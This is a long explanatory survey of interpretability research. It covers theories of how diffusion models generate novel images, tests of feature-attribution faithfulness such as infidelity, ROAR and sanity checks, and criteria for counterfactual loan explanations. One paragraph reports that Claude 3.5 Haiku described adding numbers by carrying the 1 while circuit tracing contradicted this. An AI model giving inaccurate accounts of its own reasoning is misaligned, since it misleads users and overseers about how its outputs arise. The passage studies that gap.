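Kamb and Ganguli argue that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, produce new pictures because two limits prevent them from doing the task perfectly. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network can't tell where in the picture a patch lies. They worked out the best possible estimate under both limits. Leaving aside a rescaling of the images, it is

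estimate for a pixel = Σ_p W(p) × c(p)

- p runs over every patch of the right size, from every position in every training image.
- c(p) is the value of the pixel at the centre of p.
- W(p) is proportional to exp(−‖q − p‖²/2σ²), where q is the noisy patch around the pixel. The weights add up to 1, and the training patches most similar to q get the most.

Different parts of the picture can move towards patches from different training images, producing a mosaic. The paper's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The theory allows any pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Although neither training image contains stripes, stripes two pixels wide are possible because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre. Stripes one pixel wide aren't possible, because only three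 pixels match.

#### How well it works

The paper tests the theory against networks trained on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, the CIFAR-10 photos, and faces. It measures the match with r², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the prediction accounts for none of the variation in the image. The headline figures are medians of 0.94 to 0.96, for the best match on each collection. The detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and collection. Both sets of figures are for predictions of individual images, many of which look nothing like any training image.

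The theory depends partly on the trained networks, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size from them. The patches are large early in the process and shrink to about 5 pixels across or less near the end. The theory also had to account for the edges of the image, which give the network some information about position. For one type of network trained on faces, the theory worked better when it included every pixel's exact location.

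Many diffusion models also use attention, which violates the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image affect one another directly. On 100 images from such a model, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² dropped to about 0.77, still much better than the 0.48 for a theory in which the network simply memorises. Often the model seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, which the theory can't explain.

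*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the same account to models that generate tokens instead of continuous pixel values. Locality helps because a patch has far fewer possible versions than a whole image. A black-and-white 3 × 3 patch has 512, while a 28 × 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴. The account weakens when the dataset is small and the patches or token vocabulary are large. It would presumably be harder to apply to language models, which choose from many thousands of tokens.

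#### Why images are easier than loans

The training task is probably one reason for the success. Only one function has the lowest squared error under the locality and equivariance constraints, and the theory describes that function. If training gets close to it, the random seed has little effect. Chance has much more effect on a classifier's decisions in borderline cases.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, show how stable the outputs can be. They trained two kinds of network on two separate sets of 30,000 face photos. Given the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces, which resembled one another more than they resembled the nearest training photo. Much of this similarity follows from a formula that uses only the average of the training images and how their pixels vary together. For any one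 pattern of variation, such as overall brightness, it is

result = μ + √(s²/(s² + σ²)) × (x − μ)

where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the training images along that pattern, σ² is the variance of the starting noise, and x is the starting value. If s² is 9 and σ² is 16, the square root is 3/5, so noise that starts 5 units above the mean ends 3 units above it. Two large sets of face photos have nearly the same means and variances, so the formula gives nearly the same face. When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the photos so that these statistics differed, the networks' outputs differed much more. Simon and colleagues had pointed to this kind of convergence between image generators, and here a general formula does account for part of a single output. It is only a part, though. Images closer to the formula's prediction were more consistent between networks, but the correlation was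 just 0.24.

The design of the network can also strongly affect its output. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one network on the same 1,000 photos of faces and started them from the same noise. The standard design made fairly realistic new faces. With one more layer that shrinks the image, the network mostly copied training photos, and with one fewer it produced distorted faces. A theory that left out the design would have predicted the same face from all of these networks when they started from the same noise. Copying may have been so easy because the training set was a thirtieth the size of each of Wang and colleagues' sets.

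Small prediction errors also matter more for a lending decision than for an image. An image can differ slightly from the prediction in many pixels and still be recognisably the same image. But if the lender's limit is 1 and the theory predicts a score of 0.98 when the network gives 1.02, the predicted decision is wrong even though the score is off by only 0.04.

### Does predicting an output explain it?

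Accurate prediction isn't enough, since an exact copy of the lender's network would predict every decision without explaining any. Kamb and Ganguli's theory also offers an explanation for some of the errors it predicts. Their networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the theory predicted many of the same mistakes. According to the theory, they happen because the patches are very small by the end of the process, so one part of the image develops into a leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere. This gives an engineer a reason for a particular wrong output and suggests what would have prevented it.

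But a different theory can predict the same images. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality comes from the images, because nearby pixels tend to be similar, and not from the convolutional design. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, has similar local behaviour. Their formula also matches trained networks' estimates better than earlier formulas do. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* likewise reports that combining local denoisers reproduces the networks' behaviour more accurately than previous methods did.

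Someone who only wants to predict an image can choose between these theories by their accuracy, but explaining why the trousers have three legs requires knowing whether the cause is the network's design or the data. To find out, Levine and Weiss changed one and kept the other fixed, and concluded that neither is a sufficient explanation. Their networks had the same data but produced very different images, so the data can't be the whole explanation. Three of the networks also had the same maximum patch size, and their images still differed, so locality can't fully explain the images either.

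Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, accept that Kamb and Ganguli's formula agrees closely with real networks image by image, but object that it requires a sum over every patch in the training data. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 images with 1,024 positions each, or about 51 million patches for every pixel at every step. They want a theory that summarizes the data in a few numbers. They use methods from physics to derive a simple equation for the early part of the process, and test it on a toy dataset and handwritten digits. The equation predicts how quickly distant pixels come to carry information about each other. It is much easier to understand than the formula, but it describes averages over many images rather than individual ones.

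Neither kind of theory necessarily identifies the training examples responsible for an output. Dai and Gifford, in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), argue that if the training set is large enough, it may be impossible to attribute a generated image to any part of it. Earlier studies estimated the influence of training images. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Dai and Gifford instead built a "diffusion ensemble" from which they could delete images and all their effects exactly, and found that doing so didn't change the results.

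This is compatible with the mosaic theory. The formula gives the most weight to the training patches that best match each part of a picture, but a large collection probably contains many others that match almost as well. If someone deleted the best matches, the next best would take their place and the picture would look much the same. An artist could then have a correct account of how the picture was produced and still be unable to say that it depended on any of their work.

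## How are feature attributions tested for faithfulness?

Dai and Gifford deleted training images to test whether a generated picture depended on them. Most tests of feature attributions use the same idea but delete parts of the input. If an attribution method attributes most of an applicant's score to debt, deleting debt from the input should lower the score a lot.

Faithfulness tests have to be indirect. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew how much each feature mattered to a model's decision wouldn't need to estimate it. There are now many such tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found 362 papers that each proposed a new way to evaluate explanations or a variant of an old one.

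The tests matter in practice because the methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 percent of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their everyday work. Someone who gets two different attributions for the same decision would want a test to show which one to believe.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction. It predicts how far the output will fall if someone changes the input, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

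infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

- I is a random change to the input, such as setting one feature to its baseline value.
- Φ is the explanation, with one number per feature.
- I · Φ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that actually occurs.

For the applicant at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the predicted drop in score is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Removing the debt lowers the applicant's score of 2 by 2, removing the missed payments lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. Shapley values of 1.5 for the debt and 0.5 for the missed payments predict drops of 1.5, 0.5 and 2. These predictions are off by 0.5 for each single removal, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25 for single removals, and are exact when both features are removed.

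| Method | One feature at a time | Both together | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| LIME (1.67, 0.67) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shapley values (1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients (1.33, 0.67) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.19 |

A different method scores best in each column. Gradient times input is perfect for single removals because removing one feature never pushes the unit below its threshold, so the slopes at (1, 1) still hold. It is the worst method when both features are removed. LIME does not get a perfect score in either of the first two columns, but its attribution values are the best possible for the third.

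This result holds beyond the loan example. Yeh and colleagues prove that many popular methods have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of I. If the changes are tiny, gradients are the best explanation. If I moves the whole input to the baseline, any method whose attributions add up to the total difference gets a perfect score. If I removes random sets of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, Shapley values are the best explanation.

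Low infidelity therefore shows that an explanation suits a certain kind of change to the input, and someone has to decide which changes are worth predicting the effects of. Yeh and colleagues see this as a strength, because people can choose the changes that interest them and derive the best explanation for those. For images, they suggest removing whole squares, because removing scattered pixels takes away very little information that the neighbouring pixels don't also contain.

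### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Other tests ignore the sizes of the attributions and look only at which features an explanation picks out. The best known come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people had marked the snippets of text that support each answer. Researchers call such a snippet a rationale. If R is the rationale and s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, the two measures are

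sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because removing the rest of the text barely lowers the model's predicted probability, and high comprehensiveness, because removing the rationale lowers it a lot. Using the lender's score in place of a probability, a rationale of debt alone has a sufficiency of 2 − 1 = 1 and a comprehensiveness of 2 − 0 = 2. Missed payments alone gives 2 and 1, so debt is the better reason on both measures. All four methods in the table rank debt first, so they get the same result here even where their numbers differ.

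There is some evidence that these measures are informative. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a study by Chan and colleagues, who checked how reliably different metrics could tell proper explanations from random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other metrics. This is a fairly easy test, though, and a refused applicant will probably have to choose between two plausible explanations.

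The measures can also contradict each other, and contradict infidelity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compare three explanations of the same output, using the two highest-ranked features as the rationale:

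| Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one test. The top row gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, but the model produces a score of just 1 when given only features 1 and 2, because most of feature 1's effect comes from its combination with features 3 and 4. Shanklin and colleagues built this model to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. However, they cite earlier research that borrowed reliability checks from psychology and found that popular metrics for image explanations don't measure the same thing.

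### Deleting and retraining

All of these tests run the model on inputs with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything it was trained on. If its output collapses, the cause could be the loss of an important piece or just the unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this problem by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on images with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

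Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network every time:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls. The better the method, the bigger the drop should be.

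One experiment compared removing features with and without retraining the model. It used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, so the 12 useless ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the useful ones remained.

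They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three large photo datasets. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of pixels at every level of removal. These methods also did no better than a simple edge-finding filter that has no access to the network. Averaging the explanations for 15 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the 15 explanations before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

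Some very popular methods did badly on ROAR, but the test has problems of its own. Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers were at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), so debt and missed payments always matched, and the lender's network uses only debt. An explanation that attributes the network's decisions entirely to debt is then correct. ROAR would delete debt from the records, but the retrained network would predict just as well from missed payments, so the correct explanation would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundant features and recommend testing at several levels of removal, so that the duplicates are eventually removed too.

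Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more damaging flaw. ROAR can give better scores to explanations that contain less information about the model. Suppose each case has two features, each set by a coin toss, and the correct label is the first feature. An explanation names one feature or the other, depending on the model. When it names the second, ROAR deletes that one, and the retrained network can still predict the label from the first. If all the explanations are edited to name the first feature, the ROAR score becomes perfect because that feature is always deleted, but the explanations no longer contain any information about the model.

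The same thing happens with real photos. Song and colleagues blurred the attribution maps without consulting the network again, so the blurring couldn't add information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple smoothing filter improved it in 74. They explain this by the shape of the deleted area. On bird photos, retrained networks were 71 percent accurate after half the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28 percent accurate after one random rectangle of the same size was deleted. This may partly explain why the two successful variants did so well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that those tended to remove whole objects.

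ROAR is also of little use for questions about a single decision. It gives one accuracy figure for a method over an entire dataset, and a method with a good figure could still be wrong about a particular applicant. A general theory that predicts average error has the same limitation.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that requires less computation: randomize the network's weights instead of changing the input. A lender could replace its unit's weights of 2 and 1 with random numbers and explain the same applicant again. An explanation that depends on the model should change, unlike a list of the applicant's largest inputs, which would stay the same.

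"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a second check, it trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared their explanations with those from a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative gradient values at every ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

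The results for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but dropped to zero almost immediately when they included them. So someone who judged the map by how sensible it looked could easily have mistaken an explanation of a randomised network for an explanation of the trained one.

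Critics have since shown that the check is a poor way to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a test that blurs parts of the image and records how the network's output changes. The two tests ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the randomization check, clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the blurring test.

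Binder and colleagues give two reasons. One is that a map of random dots, different every time, gets an excellent score while explaining nothing, because it changes completely when the weights do. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose the first layer of a lender's network ignores the day of the week. The day then can't affect the network's output, even after the later layers are randomised, so a faithful explanation should give it zero both before and after. The check would penalise the explanation for that consistency.

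Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted the right object for each trained network and looked different for a network with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how the experimenter draws the random weights.

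None of the critics defends explanations that ignore the model. The check still seems a good way to catch a method that gives the same explanation whatever the network does, but a better score doesn't prove that a method is more faithful.

### Data with known answers

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can try to build test cases in which they do. In the FunnyBirds dataset, each computer-drawn bird's species is determined by its combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a wingless bird isn't unfamiliar to the network. Researchers can then measure the importance of the wings by how much the network's output drops when the wings are removed.

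In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They test nine attribution methods against the resulting ground truth and conclude that current methods have significant limitations.

Their answers come from the trained network rather than from the rule that generated the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that researchers can trust answers taken from the data only if they also build the model by hand, because otherwise several different models may fit the data equally well. No single answer derived from the borrowers' records could be right for both the unit that refused Ann and the equally accurate one that refused Ben. A handmade model avoids this problem, but an attribution method that succeeds on one may still fail on a large trained model.

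If the correct answer comes from the network, researchers again have to decide what to remove. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part at a time, which puts methods that measure something else at a disadvantage. For tables of numbers, they lower a feature by a single step of 0.01 instead of removing it. For the applicant at (1, 1), lowering debt this way reduces the score by 0.02, and lowering missed payments reduces it by 0.01. If the lender capped its scores at 1.5, both reductions would be zero, and the "correct" explanation of the refusal would be that neither feature mattered.

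The ranking of methods also depends on how attributions are compared with the true answer. One of their measures treats attributions as shares of a whole and adds up the smaller of the true and estimated shares for each feature. The true shares are two-thirds and one-third. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both match these proportions exactly and score 1, while LIME scores 0.95 and Shapley values score 0.92. Integrated gradients therefore tie for first on this measure, although they had the largest error in the first column of the infidelity table.

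### Stability and agreement between methods

Some tests ignore the model's response and ask whether explanations are consistent. If two applicants are almost identical, it would be odd to give them quite different reasons. Yeh and colleagues measure this by the largest change in the explanation within a small distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

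They acknowledge the measure's obvious flaw, that an explanation that never changes is the most stable. A lender that told everyone "debt 1.5, missed payments 0.5" would get a perfect score. The measure can also penalise a correct explanation. The gradient is (2, 1) for an applicant at (0.4, 0.3), just above the unit's threshold, and (0, 0) for one at (0.35, 0.25), just below it. The explanation jumps because the model's behaviour does. Even so, Yeh and colleagues found that slightly smoothing an explanation, by averaging it over nearby inputs, usually made it both more stable and more accurate in its predictions.

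Schuster and Boge have a way to rule out the constant explanation. They call an explanation method robust only if it meets two conditions:

- d′(z₁, z₂) < ε implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
- d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ implies d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Here z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each an input with its output, and X gives the explanation of a case. The functions d′ and d measure how far apart two cases or two explanations are, and the limits depend on context. In words, similar cases must get similar explanations, and different cases must get different ones. Published examples show failures of both kinds. Adding a constant to every pixel changed some saliency maps even though the network's predictions stayed the same. In an example from Rudin, two very different predictions had nearly identical maps.

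Meeting only the first condition could be dangerous. If an invisible change to an image flipped the network's decision, a method that depended only on the input would give nearly the same reasons for opposite decisions and hide the problem.

Schuster and Boge also require explanatory robustness, which means that different methods with the same goal should agree about the same case:

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

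X̂ is a second method, and φ converts its output into a comparable form. Researchers should check that each method is robust by itself before comparing methods, because several bad methods might agree by accident. The reasoning comes from experimental science, where a result is more believable if several instruments with different weaknesses all detect it.

This is sensible as a warning sign but hard to apply strictly. The four attributions for the loan applicant give different numbers, though none is mistaken. Whether they have "the same goal" depends on how narrowly the goal is described. The rule that different cases need different explanations is also hard to apply to the lender's unit. An applicant at (0.6, 0) scores 0.2 and gets the loan, while the one at (1, 1) scores 2 and doesn't, yet the gradient is correctly (2, 1) for both. Schuster and Boge allow for exceptions, which they expect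 to be rare, by requiring only that such matches be improbable. But in a ReLU network, all inputs in the same linear region have the same gradient.

They concede that consistency doesn't make an explanation correct. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct.

### Why the tests disagree

One could conclude from all this that faithfulness is a hopeless idea, or that researchers simply haven't found the right test yet. Shanklin and colleagues reject both conclusions. They argue that a test of faithfulness always involves three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one number. They write this as

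faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν determines the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and A combines the results. They rewrite eight existing tests in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Five of them look like this:

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | Squared gap between the predicted and actual drop | Average |
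| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features at the baseline | The actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Size of the drop, where larger is better | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | Size of the drop, where smaller is better | Only one comparison |
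| Area over the perturbation curve | The input without the top feature, then the top two, and so on | Size of the drop, where larger is better | Average |

The scheme covers tests that keep the model fixed and vary the input. It leaves out ROAR, which trains a new model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight tests disagree because researchers share a general but incomplete idea of faithfulness and fill in the gaps differently. They also consider whether researchers might have rival ideas of faithfulness, or might agree on what to measure and differ only in how accurately they measure it. All eight tests judge an explanation by whether it makes a correct claim about the model's outputs, so the basic idea is the same. But the tests define different quantities, so more accurate measurement wouldn't make them agree.

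The gaps exist because an explanation can make more than one claim. If a lender tells an applicant, "The reason was your debt," this could mean that the lender would have accepted the applicant without the debt, or that the debt alone would have been enough for a refusal. For the applicant at (1, 1), the first claim is true because the score without debt is 0, but the second is false because debt alone gives a score of 1, which is within the lender's limit. Comprehensiveness tests something like the first claim and sufficiency something like the second, so their results need not agree.

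If this is right, the choice of test should depend on the particular use. Shanklin and colleagues describe three kinds of reasons that could settle that choice. Explanatory reasons come from the form of the explanation and the event it explains. Institutional reasons come from the rules about what an organisation must disclose, and normative reasons come from the purpose of disclosure.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

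Their case study concerns the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile, and uses Shapley values to divide this difference among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

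Shanklin and colleagues show that this way of choosing reasons is also a test of faithfulness. For notices of a fixed length, it gives the same ranking as a version of the correlation test that weights comparisons as Kernel SHAP does. A bank that evaluated its notices with that version would therefore always find its own selection ranked first. This result would be meaningful only if the bank could defend the choices made in the test. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of those choices.

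One is the approved profile used as the baseline. Here all three kinds of reasons support a similar choice. The notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of accepting them, so it should compare them with an accepted applicant. The official commentary on the rules gives a comparison with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark as one example. And if the notice is meant to help people qualify next time, it should compare them with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a baseline, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

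This choice can also remove some of the disagreement between methods. With the nearest accepted point, (0.6, 0.8), as the baseline, the unit stays on along the whole path to the applicant, so the methods have no threshold effect to divide between the features. Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all give 0.8 to debt and 0.2 to missed payments, and multiplying each slope by the change in its feature gives the same result. Every column of the infidelity table becomes zero. A deep network has many more thresholds, so the methods would rarely agree exactly, but a closer baseline should usually mean fewer thresholds between it and the applicant.

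The second choice is how to treat factors that act together, and here the reasons conflict. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally:

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
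|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and credit checks, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give them no reason to check that record.

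Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a complete solution. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They conclude that a bank that uses Shapley values has to explain why it should base what it tells applicants on a division of joint effects.

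This answer is more useful than another general-purpose metric would have been, but a lender can still make a respectable case for more than one test, and will presumably favour the one that suits it. Still, an applicant or a regulator can challenge a stated choice of baseline much more easily than a single unexplained faithfulness score.

### Language models and their stated reasons

Deletion tests are harder to interpret for language models. Some newer versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the attribution scores to decide how much of the text to keep. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can be unfair, because the test then removes different amounts of information for different methods, such as one that spreads its scores over a whole paragraph and one that concentrates them on three words. The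 paper proposes correcting for the expected loss before comparing methods.

A language model can also give its reasons in words, and those may be unfaithful too. Shanklin and colleagues leave such statements out of their framework. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This implied that the answer depended on the last digits of both numbers, which anyone can confirm by changing a digit and running the model again. It also implied that the model carried a 1, which no change to the prompt would directly test. The explanation could therefore have passed a test that only removed or altered parts of the prompt, although Lindsey and colleagues' tracing contradicted it.

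## How are counterfactual explanations judged by formal criteria, users and law?

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a language model's account of its own arithmetic. If a lender tells an applicant that half the debt would have led to an acceptance, anyone who can run the model can enter the lower figure and see whether the decision changes. But a true counterfactual isn't always useful. The lender's unit refuses anyone for whom 2d + m is above 2, so the lender could tell the applicant at (1, 1) about any of countless accepted inputs. Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing among them, and these often lead to different advice.

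### The formal criteria

| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The changed input gets the desired decision | Share of counterfactuals that do |
| Proximity | The change is small | Distance from the original input |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Number or share of changed features |
| Plausibility | The changed input resembles real cases | Estimated density of the data there, or distance to the nearest training examples |
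| Actionability | The person can make the change | Limits on which features the search may alter |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals offer different options | Average distance between them |
| Robustness to retraining | The advice still works after the lender retrains its model | Share of counterfactuals that the new model accepts |

Validity and sparsity are mostly a matter of counting. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, write sparsity as

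sparsity = Σᵢ 1(xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ)

where 1(…) is 1 if feature i has changed and 0 if it hasn't. When a model predicts a number, such as a house price, there is no decision to reverse. For those models, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, measure validity by the average gap between the new prediction and a target.

Researchers usually measure proximity as the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, or as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². Loan records also contain categories, such as type of job, so the measure has to combine numerical and categorical changes. Furman and colleagues add a count of changed categories, while *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses Gower distance, which scales each numerical change by the feature's range.

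Plausibility is harder to measure. Liedeker and colleagues measure the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training examples. Furman and colleagues train a second network to estimate how common such inputs are. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a network that compresses and rebuilds inputs, which should rebuild unusual ones badly. *DiCoFlex* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse the data are around a point with how sparse they are around its neighbours. If distance is measured to all past loan applicants, a counterfactual could seem realistic only because it resembles people the lender refused. Furman and colleagues avoid this by estimating how common inputs are within each predicted class.

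Actionability is usually a constraint on the search rather than a score. A lender can exclude counterfactuals that lower someone's age, and *Fair Recourse for All* lets people specify which features they are willing to change.

For a set of k counterfactuals, a simple measure of diversity is

diversity = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ dist(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ), over all pairs i < j

*DiCoFlex* uses a volume-based score for the same purpose. Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" to mean whether the features that change within one counterfactual are independent of each other. Two papers can therefore report "diversity" scores that measure unrelated properties.

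### How the choice of distance changes the advice

Each of these inputs gets a score of exactly 1 from the lender's unit, which is just low enough for an acceptance:

| Changed input (d, m) | Total change | Straight-line distance | Features changed | Score from the other seed's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.45 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
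| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The applicant has to lower 2d + m from 3 to 2. Cutting debt by 0.1 lowers this sum by 0.2, while cutting missed payments by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.1. If the aim is the least total change, the advice is therefore to cut debt by 0.5 and leave missed payments unchanged.

Straight-line distance squares each change, so one large change counts for more than two smaller ones with the same total. The shortest route runs at right angles to the limit, so the two changes are in the same proportion as the weights, 2 to 1. If missed payments fall by t, debt falls by 2t, and 2 × 2t + t = 1 gives t = 0.2. The advice is now to cut debt by 0.4 and missed payments by 0.2.

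Both pieces of advice are correct, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. An applicant who can't change their payment record could follow only the first, while one who could pay off 0.4 of the debt but not 0.5 would prefer the second.

The other criteria can change the order again. Suppose debt and missed payments were always equal in the lender's records. Then (2/3, 2/3) would be the only input in the table that looks like a real borrower, and (1, 0), which changes a single feature, would look the least like one. The lender also couldn't offer a realistic choice between reducing debt and reducing missed payments, because every realistic option would reduce both. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports the same conflict in experiments, where making explanations more plausible often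 made them less diverse, especially when the features were strongly related.

### When features cause one another

A search for counterfactuals changes some numbers on a form and keeps the others fixed. An applicant has to change their actual circumstances, which may change the other numbers too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactual explanations therefore give people a goal but don't show them how to reach it.

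In their example, a lender grants a loan if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If the other feature stays fixed, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this position save 30 percent of their salary, so that a rise in salary also raises the balance. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of an action in three steps:

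1. Use the applicant's present data to find what the causal rule leaves unexplained. Saving accounts for 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500 of the balance, so the other $2,500 has a different source.
2. Apply the action, such as a rise in salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, although the counterfactual specified $25,000. It is still true that the model would have accepted the applicant at a salary of $100,000, but as advice that figure is far too high.

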